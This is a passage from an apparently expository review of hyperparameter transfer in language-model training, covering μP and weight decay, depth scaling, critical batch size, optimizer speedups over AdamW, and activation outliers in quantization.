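| Start, same settings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Start, μP | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Later, same settings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Later, μP with standard weight decay | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Later, μP with independent weight decay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

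The experiments matched this pattern. With independent weight decay, the best base learning rate was 0.008 at both the smallest and the largest width. With standard weight decay, it rose from 0.008 to 0.064. Since μP divides the base value by 16 at the largest width, the optimizer's actual learning rate fell only by half, from 0.008 to 0.004. After retuning, the widest model reached almost the same loss with either version, so standard weight decay stopped the base learning rate from transferring but did not make the retuned model worse.

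### μP as a form of warmup

The table also shows that for most of training, μP with independent weight decay has the same effect as leaving the settings alone. The two differ mainly at the start, when μP makes the updates m times smaller. Kosson and colleagues therefore describe μP as a hidden form of warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it.

In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the updates under μP, as a fraction of those without it, are

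1 / √(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

after t steps. With m = 4 and ηλ = 0.0008, the fraction starts at 25%, reaches 50% after 1,000 steps and 79% after 2,000. In real training it rises faster.

If this explanation is right, a suitable warmup should be able to replace μP. Ordinary linear warmup didn't transfer as well, even when it lasted for half of training. But a schedule that started m times lower and rose exponentially kept the best learning rate at 0.008 for all three widths tested. The widest model's loss was slightly higher than with μP (2.81 against 2.79), and μP was somewhat more stable at high learning rates.

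The original theory and the warmup explanation both predict that learning rates can transfer, but they differ on when transfer will fail. Standard weight decay transferred worst, although it should have transferred best if the alignment assumption had held throughout training, because it keeps the relative weight update at the level that μP prescribes.

The explanations also differ on training length. In another experiment, Kosson and colleagues held the size of the weights fixed, so that the learning rate directly set the relative weight update. μP predicts that the best learning rate will then fall as 1/√C. It shifted roughly as predicted in runs of 100 steps, so testing only very short runs would have seemed to confirm the theory, but it hardly moved in runs of 1,000 or 20,000 steps.

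### The case for the original theory

Whether alignment breaks down depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), Haas, Bordt and colleagues measured the total change in the weights since the start of training. They found that the alignment of this change still barely depended on width after about 2,000 batches, as μP's theory predicts. Kosson and colleagues measured only the change from the latest step, and they think this difference may explain the disagreement.

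The two teams also defined alignment differently. Haas and colleagues compared a change's effect with the largest effect it could have on any input, while Kosson and colleagues compared the effect with the change's overall size, which makes a change spread over many directions look less aligned. Both results could be correct. The total change matters because it determines the final network, but the learning rate acts through individual steps, so the latest step seems more relevant to explaining why standard weight decay fails.

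Haas and colleagues offer another explanation for why networks without μP tolerate higher learning rates than the theory allows. With the loss function that language models use, a network's raw outputs can keep growing as the network gets wider without making training unstable.

Other measurements fall between no alignment and full alignment. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) reports slightly lower losses with learning rates that assume no alignment, but full alignment better described how the best learning rate changed with width. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), alignment was about halfway between the two, and the best rule was to scale the learning rate as width^(−3/4). For a network four times as wide, this rule divides the learning rate by 2.8 instead of 4.

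μP's success may also depend on a part of the network that this derivation doesn't cover. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token. It doesn't add up terms across the width, so μP leaves its learning rate alone. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared μP with a simpler scheme that divides every layer's learning rate by the width. The two schemes differ in four ways, so they tested all 16 combinations in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Restoring the embedding layer's higher learning rate was enough to make the simpler scheme transfer about as well as μP. Lowering it in μP made training unstable.

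This doesn't refute Kosson and colleagues, who also kept the embedding layer's learning rate fixed across widths. Kalra and Barkeshli held ηλ constant in every combination, so they never tested standard weight decay. But some of their combinations transferred reliably without weight decay, which suggests that decay isn't always essential, although they ran each configuration only once. Kosson and colleagues' partial explanation is that without decay, the weights keep growing until the relative weight update no longer depends much on the learning rate.

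### The right weight decay depends on training length

Kosson and colleagues trained every width on the same 21 billion tokens, which is about 19 tokens per non-embedding parameter for the widest model and 4,900 for the narrowest. In a compute-optimal series, wider models train for longer, so independent weight decay may be the wrong choice there.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the best value of ηλ fell as 1/C in compute-optimal training. Standard weight decay with μP produces exactly this scaling, and the paper notes that it happens to work well for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that Kosson and colleagues used. The base learning rate still transferred well from a width of 256 to 2,048, but the paper advises caution when width changes by more than a factor of ten.

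One can think of the weights as an average of updates over about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. At ηλ = 0.0008, the average covers 1,250 steps, or 6% of a 20,000-step run. If depth and batch size stay fixed, a compute-optimal model four times as wide has 16 times as many parameters and trains for 16 times as many steps. For the average to cover the same share of training, ηλ would have to fall by a factor of 16. Kosson and colleagues consider this a useful approximation, but it ignores how later updates depend on earlier ones.

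Researchers haven't settled on how ηλ should change with width. For a fourfold increase in width, Kosson and colleagues would leave it unchanged, while Fan, Liu and colleagues would halve it (*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, 2025). The compute-optimal experiments imply dividing it by 4, and the memory argument implies dividing it by 16. Kalra and Barkeshli tried the last rule in compute-optimal runs and found that the best learning rate shifted less, but that the loss's sensitivity to errors in the learning rate changed with width.

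### Depth needs its own rule

μP controls how much each layer's output changes, but it takes no account of how many layers there are. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers. If a training step pushes every layer's output in a useful direction, the changes add up, so a network four times as deep changes about four times as much.

Depth rules multiply each layer's output by L^(−a) before adding it to the list, where L is the number of layers. Researchers have mainly considered a = 0.5 and a = 1. With a = 0.5, making the network four times as deep halves each layer's contribution, and the learning rate must also halve to keep the total change the same (4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1). With a = 1, each contribution falls to a quarter and the learning rate stays the same (4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1).

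Both rules control the total change, but with a = 0.5, each layer's weights move less as the network gets deeper. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't be lazy* that the layers then behave almost like linear functions of their weights, which wastes much of the benefit of depth. The rule with a = 1, which they call CompleteP, also adjusts other settings, such as the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

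They trained models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. Only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable, although earlier researchers had argued that no value of a could do so. Without retuning, it also gave the lowest losses in runs at 20 tokens per parameter, where the choice of learning rate mattered less. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each used its best shape, and 34.4% less in models with 179 layers.

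CompleteP also changes a conclusion about the best shape for a transformer. Developers often make the width about 100 times the number of layers, based on experiments that didn't adjust the settings for depth. With CompleteP, models with a width-to-depth ratio of about 10 were still close to optimal. The deeper models in the earlier experiments may have done worse partly because their settings didn't suit their depth.

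*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives rules like CompleteP's from limits on the size of the weights and their updates, and extends them to other optimizers. The derivation makes these rules less dependent on one set of experiments, but the largest models Dey and colleagues trained were far smaller than commercial ones.

### Longer runs and larger batches

*Tensor Programs V* listed training time and batch size among the things that could change without retuning, but it had only experimental support for this. Later work found that the best learning rate falls in longer runs even when μP handles width correctly. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses the rule

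η(T) = η(T₀) × (T₀/T)^(1/3)

where T₀ is the number of steps in the short run and T the number in the long one. A run 27 times as long therefore needs a third of the learning rate. The paper tested the rule only at a width of 256 and from 5,000 to 20,000 steps.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found almost the same exponent in larger models. They fitted a formula in which the best learning rate is proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), for model size N and data size D, so ten times as much data lowers it by 55%. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and those that used the formula did better on two knowledge tests than those that used μP-style transfer. The transfer also relied on rules for weight decay and longer training, so the comparison doesn't show which part failed.

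Zhou and colleagues also found no benefit from tuning the embedding layer's learning rate separately, which seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. But Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each size instead of dividing it by the width, so the embedding layer's rate may never have become too low.

*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Settings tuned on 1 billion tokens, in a model that used 38 million parameters per token, gave stable training and competitive losses in larger models and longer runs. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the settings were the best ones.

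Changing the batch size affects how much the learning rate should fall as training gets longer. According to *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), if the batch size grows as the square root of the number of training tokens, the learning rate should fall only as the fourth root. With 100 times more tokens, it would fall to 32% of its original value, compared with 22% under the cube-root rule at a fixed batch size. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) leaves batch size out of its transfer method, partly because studies disagree about what the best batch size depends on.

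*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) combines rules for all of these quantities. Its experiments used one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule, and the paper warns that the rule for training length might change with a different schedule.

### When a small network is close enough

Even a correct scaling rule is useful only if small networks are already close to the infinite-width limit. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as width grows, but only for linear networks. It also leaves open how wide a network must be before its best learning rate is a good guide for larger ones.

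Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, work out how fast the best learning rate must converge. Near the best value, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the error squared. Suppose the loss approaches its infinite-width limit as C^(−p), and the best learning rate approaches its own limit as C^(−q). Tuning a small network and transferring the result then beats tuning the large network directly if q is greater than p/2. For example, if the loss gap shrinks as 1/√C, the error in the learning rate must shrink faster than C^(−1/4).

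They suggest that language models meet this condition because most of the improvement in training comes from a few directions of change in the weights. These directions look nearly the same at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. Wider networks gain most of their advantage from many weaker directions, which have little effect on the best learning rate. Measurements on LLaMA-style models fit this explanation, but it is still a conjecture, and the pattern was less clear with the Muon optimizer.

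Theories in which only width grows also leave out the longer training that wider networks usually get. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies width and training time growing together, which is harder because the target that the small network must approximate keeps changing. Transfer also depends on the amount of data. *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* finds that the best learning rate for test performance changes sharply around the size at which networks can first fit their training data perfectly. It stays fairly stable among networks well below that size and among those well above it.

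Ghosh and colleagues also constructed a task on which transfer fails under μP. They trained two-layer networks of increasing width, and the best learning rate seemed to have settled until it shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. A researcher who had only the narrower networks' results would have had no reason to expect the shift.

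## Critical batch size and optimizer speedups

Researchers disagree about what the best batch size depends on, partly because most enlarge models and training data together. Experiments that varied the two separately found that the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches no longer reduce training steps proportionally, depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on parameter count. The same kind of experiment undermined the claim that certain new optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW at every model size.

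### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. When the batch is small, noise dominates the estimate, so doubling the batch makes each step much more reliable and the model reaches the same loss in about half as many steps. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more tokens to the batch hardly reduces the number of steps. Developers can split a large batch among many chips and finish training sooner.

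In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed estimating the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of individual examples' gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If the noise scale is 1,000 examples, the noise in a batch of 1,000 is as large as the signal, and in a batch of 100,000 it is a tenth as large. They also described the cost of reaching a fixed loss with batch size B:

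tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

D_min is the smallest number of tokens needed to reach the loss, S_min is the smallest number of steps, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Raising the batch size from 1% to 2% of B_crit halves the steps and uses only 1% more tokens. Raising it from B_crit to ten times B_crit cuts the steps by 45% but uses 5.5 times as many tokens. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that these formulas fit language models fairly well, except at very small batch sizes.

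The noise scale is a poor estimate of the critical batch size. Its derivation assumes that training uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam and that the loss curves equally in every direction. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora et al., 2025) measured the critical batch size of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found that the noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Gradient noise explains why there is a critical batch size, but researchers have to train models to find its value.

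### Varying parameters and data separately

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences, each 512 tokens long. For each combination of model size and data, they recorded the loss reached with 256 sequences per batch, then counted the steps other batch sizes needed to reach it. They defined the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch size always halved the number of steps.

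| What grew | What stayed fixed | Critical batch size grew as | Effect of tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | Tokens per parameter | N^0.47 | 2.95 times larger |
| Parameters only | 3.07 billion tokens | N^0.087 | 1.22 times larger |
| Data only | 302 million parameters | D^0.47 | 2.95 times larger |

In the first series, the critical batch size rose from about 380,000 tokens in the smallest model to 1.3 million in the largest. The other two series show that data accounts for nearly all of this increase, although someone who had run only the first could have attributed it to model size. The small effect of parameter count may be a fitting error, because the two separate exponents add up to 0.56, while the joint series gave 0.47.

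The fitted rule for data is

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is in millions of tokens and B is in sequences of 512 tokens. For 3 billion training tokens, it gives about 990 sequences, or 500,000 tokens. For 30 billion it gives about 2,900 sequences, or 1.5 million tokens, so ten times more data roughly triples the critical batch size. (Bergsma and colleagues quote the rule with both quantities in tokens, which makes every batch about 30% larger but leaves the ratio unchanged.) *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the rule to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens.

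The Cerebras-GPT family shows how easily an effect of training data can be mistaken for an effect of model size. Its developers raised the batch size about ninefold between the smallest and largest models, but training tokens also grew 117-fold, and the rule predicts a 9.4-fold increase in batch size from the data alone.

Zhang and colleagues also enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million parameters, once by doubling its width and once by quadrupling its number of layers. Batch size affected both versions equally, so unlike the learning rate, it doesn't need a separate rule for depth.

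A small model can therefore stand in for a large one if it trains on the same number of tokens. To find the critical batch size for 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens, a researcher could use a 151-million-parameter model and an eighth of the computation. If the researcher matched tokens per parameter instead, the small model would train on 3 billion tokens, and the estimate would be too small by a factor of about 2.7.

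### Why data would matter more than width

Zhang and colleagues support the two halves of their result with different theories. For parameter count, they use the infinite-width limit behind μP. If the batch size, number of steps and data order stay fixed, a network's loss approaches a limit as its width grows. All sufficiently wide networks should then respond to batch size the same way, so the critical batch size must level off.

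The measurements are better evidence than the proof, which doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the result to hold and covers gradient descent, not Adam. Like μP, the proof also unrealistically assumes a fixed batch and unlimited width.

The theoretical argument for data size uses linear regression with a single pass through D examples. The model must take enough steps to get from its starting point to a good solution and see enough examples to average out their noise. When noise is the main source of error, the best number of steps grows more slowly than D, so the rest of the new data can go into larger batches. If batch size grows as D^0.47, ten times more data means batches about 3 times larger and about 3.4 times more steps. The theory explains why the critical batch size grows with D, but it doesn't predict the value 0.47, because its exponent depends on the structure of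 the data.

### Later measurements

Bergsma and colleagues repeated the test with weight decay and a falling learning rate, neither of which Zhang and colleagues used in their main runs, and trained some models on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. They got an exponent of 0.462. Their 111-million-parameter models drifted below the trend as tokens per parameter rose, so the trend may be less reliable for small models trained for a very long time. They also found that an older rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which relates the critical batch size to the loss, works only among models with the same parameter count or the same tokens per parameter.

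Merrill and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes within a run. They took checkpoints from OLMo's training, continued each one for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't raise the loss. The critical size began near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens. The pattern was much the same at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which adds to the evidence that the critical batch size doesn't depend on model size. But if the critical size stops rising within a run, it is unclear why it should keep growing as D^0.47 as runs get longer.

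*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Under the 2018 formulas, a smaller batch always needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with a constant learning rate, which many developers now use for most of training, lowering it only at the end. Smaller batches needed fewer tokens to reach high losses but more tokens to reach low ones. They propose replacing the critical batch size with two quantities, the smallest batch that can reach a given loss and the batch that reaches it with the fewest tokens. Both increase as the loss falls. However, the runs used the same learning rate at every batch size, and small batches usually need a lower one than large batches, so retuning might remove part of the reversal.

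Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the data term of the loss law into one term for batch size M and one for the number of steps K:

L = L0 + A/N^a + B/M^b + C/K^c

When fitted to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and steps, this law reproduces Zhang and colleagues' pattern. This is only weak evidence that parameter count doesn't affect the best batch size, because the formula gives N a separate term, which rules out any such effect. The fit also put L0 at about zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable. Schaipp concludes that the law doesn't fully capture the effect of model size.

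Researchers agree more about the minor role of parameter count than about how fast batch size should grow with data. The batch size that gives the lowest loss, which is smaller than the critical size, grows as data to the power 0.57 according to Schaipp and about 0.4 according to Bergsma and colleagues. With ten times as much data, the batch would be 3.7 times as large by the first estimate and 2.5 times by the second. These measurements come almost entirely from Adam and AdamW, and Schaipp notes that Muon, a newer optimizer, tolerates larger batches.

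### What matrix-based optimizers do

AdamW adjusts each weight using the history of that weight's own gradient, whereas optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat the weights in a layer as a whole matrix. The gradient of a matrix is a sum of separate directions of change, each with its own strength. Suppose three directions have strengths of 100, 10 and 1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the third, but Muon moves them about the same distance along all three. This helps the model learn patterns that produce only weak gradients. Finding the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the equalized update with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

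This explanation does not depend on parameter count, and nearly all the weights in a large transformer are in matrices, so it was reasonable to expect a similar advantage at every size. Early results seemed to confirm this. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which Muon was consistently twice as fast as AdamW between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A twofold speedup usually means AdamW would need twice as many tokens to reach the same loss.

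*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten other optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW, using models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. All the models had 32 layers, so they differed in width but not depth. The best speedup was 1.4 times, in the smallest model. It fell to about 1.3 times at 300 and 520 million parameters and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, Muon no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks (66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW).

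At each of the three smaller model sizes, the speedups of the best matrix-based optimizers increased with more data. Raising parameters and data together would therefore have mixed this trend with the opposite trend for parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted loss laws to 16 runs, and these predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters with compute-optimal data, but they didn't train a model of that size.

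### Weak baselines and early comparisons

Much of the original twofold speedup came from poor tuning of AdamW. Several papers that introduced new optimizers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast in a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for the Lion optimizer.

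Poor tuning can reverse how an optimizer's advantage appears to change with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared ordinary Muon with a version that changes how weight decay works, in very small models that used 1.9 to 15 million parameters per token. When both versions used the same settings, the new version's advantage shrank as models grew, from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte of text. After Xin tuned each version, about 90% of the advantage disappeared, but the remainder grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte.

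Another mistake is to compare optimizers before training ends, because an optimizer that leads halfway through a run may finish behind. Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which often makes the loss drop sharply, and the drop differs between optimizers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, loss curves sometimes crossed more than once during this phase. Changing the weight decay alone could make the loss fall faster at first and then flatten too early.

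The ranking can also change between finished runs of different lengths, but in that case it really does depend on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the compute-optimal amount of data, while SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, generally overtook it at eight times that amount. With 16 times the compute-optimal amount, SOAP beat Muon at both 130 and 300 million parameters.

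### Whether size causes the rest of the decline

The speedup still fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times as models grew, even with better tuning and comparisons of only finished runs. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* attributes such declines mainly to how researchers choose settings for larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate followed μP scaling and weight decay was inversely proportional to width. Without the correct scaling, their advantage quickly vanished as models grew.

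Small errors in tuning matter because the differences in loss are tiny. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 193 billion tokens, a speedup of 1.4 lowers the loss by only 0.018, and a speedup of 1.1 lowers it by 0.005. Settings that raised Muon's loss by 0.013 would therefore make a speedup of 1.4 look like 1.1. Wen and colleagues chose their settings at this size by extrapolating from smaller models. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters showed that the extrapolated AdamW settings were within 0.003 of the best loss, but the search covered only AdamW and used an eighth of the data. Size may still reduce the speedup, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of slightly worse settings for Muon.

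Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ranked the optimizers differently from Wen and colleagues in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which covered about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradient. Neither is matrix-based. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, where reducing noise helps most, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Semenov and colleagues did use batches of 1 million tokens at 720 million parameters, but Wen and colleagues consider the learning rates in those runs too low. An optimizer's advantage can therefore depend on how the batch size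 compares with the critical batch size, which changes with the amount of data.

Semenov and colleagues also found that AdamW narrowed the loss gap with SOAP and a version of Muon in longer runs. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that more data increases the speedup, because the loss gap can shrink even when the speedup does not. For example, if the speedup stayed at 1.4, the loss advantage in a 1.2-billion-parameter model would still fall from 0.039 at 24 billion tokens to 0.018 at 193 billion, because the loss curve flattens.

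The same applies to *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), which used Muon for some of the matrices in a 130-million-parameter model built on Mamba-2, an alternative to the transformer. After about 19 times the compute-optimal amount of data, Muon's lead in loss had narrowed to 0.017. By the Chinchilla law, that is still a speedup of roughly 1.2. However, the law was fitted to transformers, and the experiment used a single random seed.

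### A reversal after fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss is useful only if it leads to a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four datasets. They measured how well the models learned the new data and how much their loss on the original text worsened. Muon gave the better tradeoff between the two when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did when there was enough, even though Muon still had the lower pretraining loss.

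On a dataset of math questions, the reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter one. A researcher who tested the smallest model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter would prefer Muon, which would be the wrong choice for the largest model at the same ratio. In total tokens, however, the two reversals are fairly close, at 9.6 billion and 6 billion. As with the critical batch size, matching total tokens would have been a better guide than matching tokens per parameter, although the point of reversal varies between datasets.

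Li and colleagues trace the reversal to how easily fine-tuning disturbs a model's predictions. They divide the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score by the spread of the wrong scores. When this ratio is higher, small changes are less likely to push a wrong token to the top. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio after little pretraining, but those trained with AdamW had it after a lot. They also proved that more data shifts this ratio against Muon, but the proof covers only the first update of a simple memory model and uses plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

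### Muon in larger models

Companies have used Muon to train models far larger than those in these experiments. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. This shows that Muon works at that scale and that several developers considered it worth using, but measuring the speedup would require a matching run with a well-tuned AdamW.

The largest matched comparison here, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), trained image generators of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters for 60,000 steps with each optimizer. Muon had a lower loss throughout the main part of training at all four sizes, and its best image-quality scores were 13–19% better. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. Wen and colleagues put Muon's extra computation at under 10% with a good implementation, so whether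 an advantage per step or per token saves time depends on the software and hardware.

Muon's approximation could also introduce a dependence on model size. Its few rounds of matrix multiplication don't fully equalize very weak directions, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* found that the typical strength of a direction, relative to the whole gradient, falls as models grow from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In all but the last layers, it falls by only about 44% for each tenfold increase in parameters (N^−0.25), and the paper concludes that the usual approximation should remain accurate enough for those layers at much larger sizes.

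## Activation outliers blamed on model size

Developers often compress a trained model by storing its numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. In 2022, a common 8-bit method seemed to work well up to about 6 billion parameters and then fail badly, because larger models produced a few extremely large activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). Many researchers first attributed this effect to model size, but later experiments traced much of the problem to training choices such as weight decay and the optimizer. Researchers had therefore overestimated the effect of size, whereas in most of the earlier cases they overlooked an effect of size or training length.

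### How one large activation spoils the rest

Models usually store each number in 16 bits. Converting the numbers to 8-bit integers, from −127 to 127, halves the memory they need. The simplest method scales a whole table of numbers by its largest absolute value and rounds:

q = round(127 × x / max|x|)

If the largest activation is 3.5, neighboring levels are 0.028 apart, and an activation of 0.2 is stored as the integer 7, which converts back to 0.193. If a single activation is 60, the levels are 0.47 apart. The 0.2 then rounds to zero, and every activation between −3.5 and 3.5 rounds to one of only 15 levels.

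A more careful method gives each token's list of activations its own scale, so that a large value in one token doesn't affect the others. This doesn't help when the large values appear in the same few dimensions, called outlier features, for nearly every token. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found about 150,000 outliers when a 6.7-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. They kept those dimensions in 16 bits and converted the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits, which preserved performance in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

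Deleting the outliers isn't an option in a finished model. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. They examined ten models, including these six:

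| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread from about 60% of layers to all of them. But different organizations trained the models on either side of this jump, using different software and data. Within the Fairseq family, the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and it could have been gradual.

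Dettmers and colleagues noticed that the number of outlier dimensions was more consistently related to perplexity than to model size. The number never fell as perplexity improved, but it did not always rise with size, since the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had fewer outliers than the smaller Fairseq model. They concluded that size was only one of several factors, along with the amount and quality of training data. The relationship with perplexity doesn't establish the cause either, because size, data and training settings all affect perplexity.

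Whether quantization appears to harm small models or large ones more also depends on the method. With the simplest 8-bit method, the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model rose from 25.65 to 87.76, while that of a 13-billion-parameter model rose only from 12.45 to 19.08. With the best method that used 8 bits throughout, the small model's perplexity was almost unchanged at 25.72, but the large model's still rose to 13.47.

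### Changing the training recipe

Two models of nearly the same size gave another reason to doubt that size was the cause. Meta's OPT-175B was hard to quantize, while BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, was much easier. They differed in too many ways to show why. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, therefore trained models with one architecture and varied four settings:

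- weight decay (0.001, 0.01 or 0.1)
- dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training
- gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient
- the 16-bit number format used in training, either fp16 or bf16, which covers a wider range of values less precisely

They ran the main comparison at 6 billion parameters and measured how much the average score on eight tasks dropped when both weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits. The drop was 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and 1.36% with 0.001. Gradient clipping eliminated the drop even at the lower weight decay. The largest drop was 1.73%, with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01, while bf16 with the same weight decay showed no drop. The models had similar scores before quantization, so the differences don't come from some models being worse to begin with.

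These effects are small compared with the noise. Quantization appeared to improve one model by about 0.7%, and nearly half of the 1.36% loss came from a single task, LAMBADA. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than the exact figures.

Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train four models fully:

| Parameters | Average score before | Average score after 8-bit quantization |
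|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59.36 | 58.85 |
| 6B | 72.67 | 72.18 |
| 13B | 72.83 | 72.59 |
| 52B | 77.31 | 77.39 |

Elsewhere the paper reports that the 52-billion-parameter model lost 0.24% or 0.26%, which is still very small. On three of the tasks, the model lost only 0.01%, whereas OPT-66B had lost about 42% in an earlier test. This disproves the claim that large models inevitably become hard to quantize.

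The experiment leaves open whether size matters. Nobody trained the 52-billion-parameter model with the bad settings, and at 6 billion parameters even the worst settings lowered performance by less than 2%, compared with 42% for OPT. Size could still amplify the damage from bad settings, or OPT's problem could have another cause, such as its architecture, which Ahmadian and colleagues did not vary.

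The role of outliers is also less clear than that of the settings. None of the team's 6-billion-parameter models had any outlier dimensions by the 2022 definition. When the team lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, the model that lost 1.73% had six outlier dimensions, but the one that lost 1.36% still had none.

Measurements of newer models suggest that a model's size affects its largest activations, but much less than how developers build and train it. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest activation usually rose with size within a family. In Qwen2.5, it rose from about 8,000 at 1.5 billion parameters to 31,000 at 32 billion. Differences between families were far greater. The largest activation was about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B, compared with roughly 1,800 in Qwen3.5 27B. These comparisons can't isolate a cause,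 but a researcher who predicted the largest activation from parameter count alone could easily be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### A cause at every size, a visible effect only in large models

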